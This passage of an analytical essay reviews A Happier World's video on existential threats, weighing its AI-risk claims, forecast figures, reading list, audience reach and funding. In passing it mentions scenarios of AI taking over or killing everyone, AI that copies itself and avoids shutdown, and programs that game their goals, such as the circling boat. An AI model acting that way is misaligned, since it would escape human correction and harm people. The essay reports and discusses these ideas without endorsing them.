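An even lower number, 0.12%, came up in an EA Forum discussion that Willems joined. A post gave it as the superforecasters' average p(doom) after months of discussion with AI safety advocates. A participant in the study objected that the question had been about literal extinction. This person put p(doom) at 20–30% but the chance of extinction below 5%.

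Willems was surprised, because he thought p(doom) meant extinction. He looked up the study and found that its definition was slightly wider, also counting a collapse in which the world's population stayed below one million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. An AI that permanently took power but let a few million people live comfortably would still not count, though it could well have destroyed humanity's potential in Ord's sense.

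He also noticed that the researchers had deliberately looked for forecasters sceptical about AI, so their answers are weak evidence about superforecasters in general. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts, and had them discuss the subject for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The sceptics' median estimate moved from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to new attention from politicians and the public after GPT-4, so the debate only partly explains even that small convergence.

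The groups disagreed much less about the long run. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy, and the concerned group gave 40%. They differed mostly about speed. The concerned group expected that by 2045 AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, and the sceptics expected this by 2450.

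The sceptics generally distrusted long theoretical arguments, but said demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. One of the most informative events for both groups would be a credible evaluator finding, by 2030, that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown. The experiments and break-ins of the past two years are at least a step in that direction, so the people who gave the 0.12% estimate would probably give a higher one now.

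In the same discussion, Willems said he had known that existential risk could include the permanent loss of humanity's potential, but "simply never took that second part seriously". He had assumed that losing control to AI would lead to extinction anyway, which he called "probably naive". The threats video nevertheless gives the broad definition, which includes dystopia. Viewers who hear that definition and then hear about an AI killing everyone to eliminate cancer will probably assume, as he did, that losing control would lead to extinction.

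### When could it happen?

Both of the presenters' dates come from Metaculus questions that opened in 2020, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* and *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The forecasts have changed as follows:

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Threats video, 2022 | 2027 | 2040 |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
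| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| About March 2026 | April 2028 | August 2032 |

The presenters said that the dates were getting "eerily closer". The estimate for general AI had moved ten years closer by early 2025, but it then moved back by two or three years. The date for weakly general AI has barely moved. The presenters give only single years, which suggests much more certainty than Metaculus forecasters have. In February 2025, the middle half of their forecast for general AI ran from October 2026 to April 2038.

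The definitions of AGI also differ. The presenters mean an AI that matches humans at everything, whereas Metaculus uses a fixed set of tests, including assembling a complicated model car. An AI could transform science while still being bad at assembling model cars. All these forecasts predate the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI's mathematical results prompted the complaint "They have annihilated my field of research" in a *Le Monde* headline.

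*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, has AI overtaking people within a few years. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the same group's mid-2026 check of its predictions, puts actual progress at about 70–90% of the predicted speed. Willems has written that he thinks timelines are probably longer than in that scenario.

The presenters say the threat might emerge when general AI arrives. That timing is a reasonable guide to urgency, but not a prediction of when a catastrophe would happen. Ord calculates that humanity has an 80% chance of getting through the transition.

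The careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated in 2022 that about 400 people worked on AI safety, with a range of 200 to 1,000, so the script's "less than a thousand" was careful. It is not safe to repeat in 2026, because the field has grown. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, didn't exist when the presenters wrote the script.

### The thinkers and the reading list

Ord spent years studying existential risks, and his numbers are useful mainly because few people have estimated so many risks side by side. The video's strongest authority on AI is Stuart Russell, who came up with the coffee example and co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI. The presenters recommend two books, Russell's *Human Compatible* and *The Alignment Problem* by the science writer Brian Christian. Christian's book is mostly about how existing systems go wrong, for example by being biased, and would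 suit viewers who find the catastrophe scenarios far-fetched. The presenters also suggest the YouTube channel of Rob Miles, who specialises in AI safety, for "more rigorous versions" of their arguments.

These are good choices, but all of them are on the worried side. The presenters say several times that experts disagree, yet they don't name a sceptic or recommend anything by one.

The appeal to Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Alan Turing is weaker. Hawking told the BBC in 2014 that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and Gates wrote in 2015 that he was concerned about superintelligence. But Hawking was a physicist, and neither had done research on the question. Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, but he was talking about machines outstripping human intelligence, not badly specified goals. The mathematician Norbert Wiener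 would have been a better choice for the alignment problem itself, because he warned in 1960 that people must be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want.

### Is disagreement a reason for caution?

The presenters argue that caution is prudent when experts disagree about a risk, and that it would be "foolish" to assume everything will be fine because a small portion of experts think so. They don't ask viewers to accept any particular estimate.

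A simple calculation supports them. Suppose someone trusts the sceptics in Rosenberg's study nine times as much as the concerned group. The combined estimate is then 0.9 × 0.12% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%. The high estimates dominate the result unless they get almost no weight. Even some of the sceptics would find a 2.1% risk alarming, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". But this reasoning lets a small group make any danger look serious by giving it a high enough probability, so it matters whether their arguments are good. The AI researchers' median of 5% helps here because it doesn't depend on trusting the most alarmed people.

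Even if the total risk is only 1 in 100 and not 1 in 6, the presenters ask, would you board a plane with those odds of crashing? Most people wouldn't, but a flight lasts a few hours and Ord's estimates cover a century. Spread evenly, 1 in 100 per century is about 1 in 10,000 per year, which is close to an American's yearly risk of dying on the road, a risk people routinely accept. The existential risk is worse because everyone would die together and there would be no later generations. That is the point of the whole series, but the presenters leave it out of the comparison. A passenger also loses little by staying at home, whereas giving up advanced AI would mean giving up the help with climate change and poverty that the presenters hope for.

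The presenters also say that, with luck, AI may turn out like the Y2K bug, a disaster that people prepared for and prevented. Programmers knew that the old software failed because it stored years as two digits, and they knew how to fix it and exactly when the failures would come. With AI, the presenters themselves say that no proposed solution is viable yet, so preparation might cost a lot and still not work. That is more a reason to start early or slow down than to expect AI to turn out as well as Y2K did.

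It is harder to say what caution requires of someone who could build AI. Willems faced this question in 2025, when three people from the research group Epoch AI founded Mechanize, a startup that makes training environments and data and aims to automate the whole economy. He wrote on the EA Forum that he was very concerned this might be "another situation like Anthropic", in which people with links to effective altruism end up accelerating AI. He asked the founders to explain why they thought the project was low-risk and suggested a public debate.

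An Anthropic employee replied that the cases were not very similar, because Anthropic's founders had set out to make AI go well and Mechanize hardly claimed any altruistic motive. Willems agreed that the distinction was important, but he was worried about effects, and a well-meaning company can still make its rivals hurry. Another commenter thought the founders had already heard the usual concerns, since they had debated AI safety for years. Willems answered, much as in the video, that people should be cautious when so much may be at stake.

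In a LessWrong comment about Anthropic joining the race to AGI, Willems explains caution as choosing actions with a high expected value and little potential for harm when trying to do good. He could imagine Anthropic meeting the first condition but not the second. But staying out could also be harmful if it leaves the most powerful AI to companies that care less about safety. Someone who believes that can work at Anthropic and consider it the cautious choice. Willems's principle would favour a slowdown that applied to everyone, but it leaves open what one careful company should do while the others carry on.

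## Tone, reach and reception

In the threats video, the presenters introduce frightening subjects with jokes. The video opens with a black bear that climbed a fence at a US air defence site during the Cuban missile crisis. A bad wire at another base set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to jets armed with nuclear weapons. The presenters begin the AI segment by asking whether viewers have ever been so frustrated by a video game that they wanted to write a program to win it for them. After giving the examples of the Tetris program and the circling boat, they say these are "mostly comedic errors" but the stakes can be much higher. They later ask viewers to imagine similar mistakes in AI that controls supply chains, financial systems or the whole internet.

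The jokes make the argument easy to follow, because anyone who finds the boat funny has already understood how a goal can go wrong. But they are about programs doing silly things, and a few minutes later viewers have to imagine a program too clever for anyone to stop.

The presenters also gain some credibility by starting with a danger they dismiss, which shows viewers that they don't take every disaster film seriously. They summarise the plots of *Armageddon* and *Deep Impact*, then give odds of about 1 in 150 million that an asteroid as big as the one that killed the dinosaurs will hit Earth this century.

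They treat *The Terminator* in a similar way, saying that AI doesn't need to look like a robot to send humanity "down a path of destruction". Their examples are a system that tries to reverse climate change but ruins the atmosphere in some other way, and one that grows a company by seizing all of Earth's resources. Before discussing the risks, they briefly mention the benefits, saying that AI might help solve climate change and poverty and would probably be the most impactful invention in history.

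Near the end of the segment, a presenter admits that this "might all sound like crazy talk" and doesn't blame anyone for being sceptical, since a short video can't do justice to such a complex subject. The video ends with a request for viewers to point out mistakes in the comments. A Happier World makes a similar admission in the lock-in video, but after barely any argument. Acknowledging doubt is more useful in the threats video, because viewers have heard a case they can examine and are referred to two books for further reading.

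The video ends by suggesting that viewers become politically active and argue for sensible long-term policies, work for an organisation that reduces existential risks, or look for a job on the 80,000 Hours job board. These suggestions apply to every risk in the video. For AI, the presenters name research centres at Berkeley and Cambridge and say the field needs many more researchers. That is good advice for a computer science student, but it gives a 16-year-old or a nurse little to do. The pandemics segment makes more concrete proposals, such as testing wastewater for new viruses and killing airborne ones with ultraviolet light.

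### Willems on reaching a lay audience

Willems has since commented on *AI 2027*, a better-known attempt to explain AI risk to the public. He thought it was "great" because other approaches would not have attracted as much attention. He guesses that it does more good than harm even if its dates are too early, provided readers understand the dangers and find the sequence of events believable.

The other is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for halting the development of superhuman AI. A LessWrong reviewer who had written a rival introduction to the subject complained that the book was too short and that its takeover scenario read like science fiction, and wanted careful extrapolation from real events instead. Willems, who had tried to read the book as a layperson would, thought it did "a really great job". He considered the length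 right for newcomers and was very confident that most readers would much prefer a clear story to extrapolations. He conceded that people pick holes in stories, but thought the book's many caveats dealt with this. He also allowed that the parables might still be too close to science fiction for some people.

Willems particularly liked that the scenario answers the common question of how exactly AI would take over and kill everyone. The threats video doesn't answer it. It describes each catastrophe in a sentence or two and never follows one system from its first mistake to the end. By the standard Willems now applies, his own AI segment lacks what lay audiences most want. He had already moved in this direction by spring 2024, when he wrote that the channel used to focus on explaining the most important topics concisely and now put more weight on storytelling and striking visuals. He gave the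 video on lead poisoning as an example of the new approach.

Willems's opinion that stories work better is limited evidence of how audiences respond. He is an experienced video-maker, but he already accepts the argument and may not notice which parts of a story a sceptic would find far-fetched.

### How many people watched

By spring 2024, each of the channel's long videos had between 1,000 and 13,000 views. Willems does not give a separate count for the threats video. He had invited EA groups to show it at their events, where a single view may represent many viewers.

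| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Views gained | 29,904 | 39,795 |
| Subscribers gained | 432 | 1,776 |
| Average view duration | 2 min 19 s | 3 min 35 s |
| Share of an average-length video (11 min 40 s) | about 20% | about 31% |

Willems sometimes paid for adverts, which raised the channel's view and subscriber counts. He warns that these counts are meaningless if people don't watch the videos, and prefers to judge the channel by how long they keep watching.

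Another of his figures suggests that many of the views came from adverts. YouTube lets a channel earn money from viewers' donations once it has 3,000 public watch hours in a year, and from advertising once it has 4,000. A Happier World had about 300, but 39,795 views of 3 minutes 35 seconds each would come to almost 2,400 hours. Most of the gap is probably because YouTube doesn't count advert views or views in its feed of short videos towards these thresholds. The two figures also cover slightly different twelve-month periods. If people who found the long videos without adverts also watched for 3 minutes 35 seconds on average, 300 hours would be only about 5,000 views a year for the whole channel.

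The AI segment starts roughly halfway through the script, or 12 to 15 minutes in at an ordinary speaking pace. At the channel's average viewing time of 3 minutes 35 seconds, the presenters would still be talking about asteroids or climate change. Some people leave within seconds and others watch to the end, but most people who clicked on the video probably left before the AI segment, unless they skipped ahead. This inference relies on figures for the whole channel, and the threats video may have held viewers better or worse than the others.

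### Reception

Each post on the EA Forum has a score based on readers' votes. Among the 12 videos on Willems's page, the threats video ranks sixth with 17 points, and the lock-in video has 23. The highest-scoring are the video about helping farmed animals without going vegan, with 40, and the first pandemic video, with 37. The voters are mostly people who already know the arguments, so the scores are weak evidence of how the young newcomers Willems wants to reach respond to the videos.

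The only comment under the threats video is his own note that he has added a transcript. A commenter on the lock-in video loved the set, the script, the "interesting topic" and the decision to appear on camera, and ended with "Everything is awesome!" The praise is for the whole video, of which AI is only a small part.

Willems also mentions that the philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired much of effective altruism, shared two of the channel's videos. The posts date from July 2021 and February 2022, based on the numbers in their links, before either AI-related video came out. Willems later interviewed Singer for a video on sentientism, which isn't about AI risk either.

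There is hardly any evidence of what ordinary viewers thought of the AI segment, and no independent review of it is known. A Happier World asked EA Forum readers to take a survey on the channel's "pain points", and particularly wanted answers from people who had never watched it. The announcement included no results.

### Funding

Most of the money came from the EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for projects that help effective altruism grow. Its *May 2021* report lists a first grant of $24,000. Buck Shlegeris, who explained the grant in the report, thought that EA-related YouTube channels might do a lot of good and that Willems seemed capable of making good videos. He was "very impressed" by the pandemic video Willems had made as a student, and hoped the grant would give him time to improve.

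AI played a small part in the reasoning. Shlegeris called the argument similar to the one for Rational Animations, a new channel that received $30,000 in the same round. In that case, he had pointed to Rob Miles, whose videos introduce people to AI safety and give those who already know a little a reason to learn more. He thought Rational Animations would most likely never produce much strong content, but that its makers would still gain useful experience.

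The second grant was $65,500, to top up the first and pay Willems for another 12 months. In *September-December 2021*, Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues cite as reasons the quality of his videos, some of which the EA community had received very well, and the value of having video makers in the movement. Both funding decisions came before the AI-related videos. The two grants total $89,500. The fund supported him until 1 March 2024, so it presumably made at least one more grant.

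Willems applied again in January 2024 and learned on 8 March that the fund had refused without giving reasons. He suspected that the channel's uncertain prospects and slow output had counted against him, along with a higher bar for grants. In explaining this, he wrote that he had made about 2.4 long videos and 1.4 short ones per month since April 2021, but that would mean more than 80 long videos, and he had made 14. He probably meant one long video every 2.4 months and one short one every 1.4 months. This roughly fits his totals, and elsewhere in the same post he says he made less than one long video every two months.

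He then turned to Manifund, a website where donors can support charitable projects. He asked for $55,000 to work on the channel for a year, with a minimum of $10,000, which he later lowered to $2,500. He raised $2,790, which paid for about a month's work on the wastewater video, but he didn't finish it in that time. He then paused fundraising indefinitely.

The donors' comments are friendly, but none is about AI. Austin Chen had watched part of the lead poisoning video and found it "well-produced and informative". Another donor, Jason, had read good things about Willems's work and was encouraged by signs that it led people to donate. Anton Makiievskyi thought the price per minute of people's attention was already good and could improve at least tenfold.

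### Was it worth the money?

Willems was less sure than Makiievskyi. Looking at the costs and results so far, he wrote that the channel had "likely not been very cost-effective". He presented it as a gamble, in which donors accept probable failure for the chance of a very large success. Kurzgesagt, a science channel he admires, had nearly 20 million subscribers, and he thought that reaching even a fraction of that audience might persuade dozens of people to take up high-impact careers. Many successful YouTubers made videos for years before anyone noticed them, but he admitted that he couldn't say how many years it was worth trying before giving up.

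A rough calculation supports his doubt. Viewers watched the channel for about 143,000 minutes in 2023. At $55,000 for a year's work, that is about 2.6 minutes per dollar. Abramovitch and Austin (2025) calculate in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* that a dollar would buy about 8 minutes of attention through YouTube adverts, or about 10 by paying people the average global income to watch. The estimate for A Happier World excludes its short videos on TikTok and Instagram but includes views from adverts.

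Dedicated AI safety channels do much better, averaging about 120 minutes per dollar according to Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, an advertisement for a training programme. To match that at the same cost and average viewing time, A Happier World would need about 1.8 million views a year, far more than Makiievskyi's tenfold improvement would bring.

Abramovitch and Austin also tried to adjust for the quality of the attention by multiplying the minutes by three factors: how influential the audience is, how well the video gets an important message across, and how closely that message matches what the donor wants people to hear. On this measure, good channels produce about 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. The factors are subjective, and some of the data were disputed. One creator said his viewing time was listed as ten times too low and his costs as three times too high,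 and that correcting this raised his score from 18 to 389. Abramovitch and Austin accepted some corrections but insisted on counting unpaid work as a cost. Even a tenfold error would not close the gap between A Happier World and the average in Mox's advertisement.

For comparison, AI in Context, a channel run by 80,000 Hours, has passed 10 million views with its first video, about *AI 2027*, and 3 million with its second, about the "MechaHitler" episode. The first video cost about $126,000 including staff time, more than Willems's two recorded grants combined. If later promotion cost little, that is about 1.3 cents per view, compared with about $1.40 for A Happier World's views in 2023.

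The channel later made a video based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so it has adapted both of the works Willems praised. Its success fits his belief in stories, but it also had money and a professional team, and it started in 2025, when far more people were interested in AI than in January 2023. Still, one commenter thought the video about the book might be too technical for a general audience, and the team admitted it could have explained the next steps better in its earlier videos.

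Even the largest channels struggle to persuade viewers to act. A commenter on *Kurzgesagt* (2022), an EA Forum post about a Kurzgesagt film on humanity's long-term future, reported that 3,134 people had clicked through to an article by 80,000 Hours after 4.2 million views, a rate of 0.07%. At that rate, a video with 13,000 views would send about ten people to the job board. A small channel's viewers may be more committed, and Willems says that hundreds of his viewers clicked on charity links he left under his videos.

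Videos can also have a large effect by influencing only a few viewers. When Abramovitch asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, everyone mentioned Rob Miles first, and three said they worked in the field because of his videos. The best case for A Happier World would be a similar effect on a smaller scale. Willems reports that several friends from outside the movement donated to effective charities after watching, but he mentions nobody who went into AI safety.
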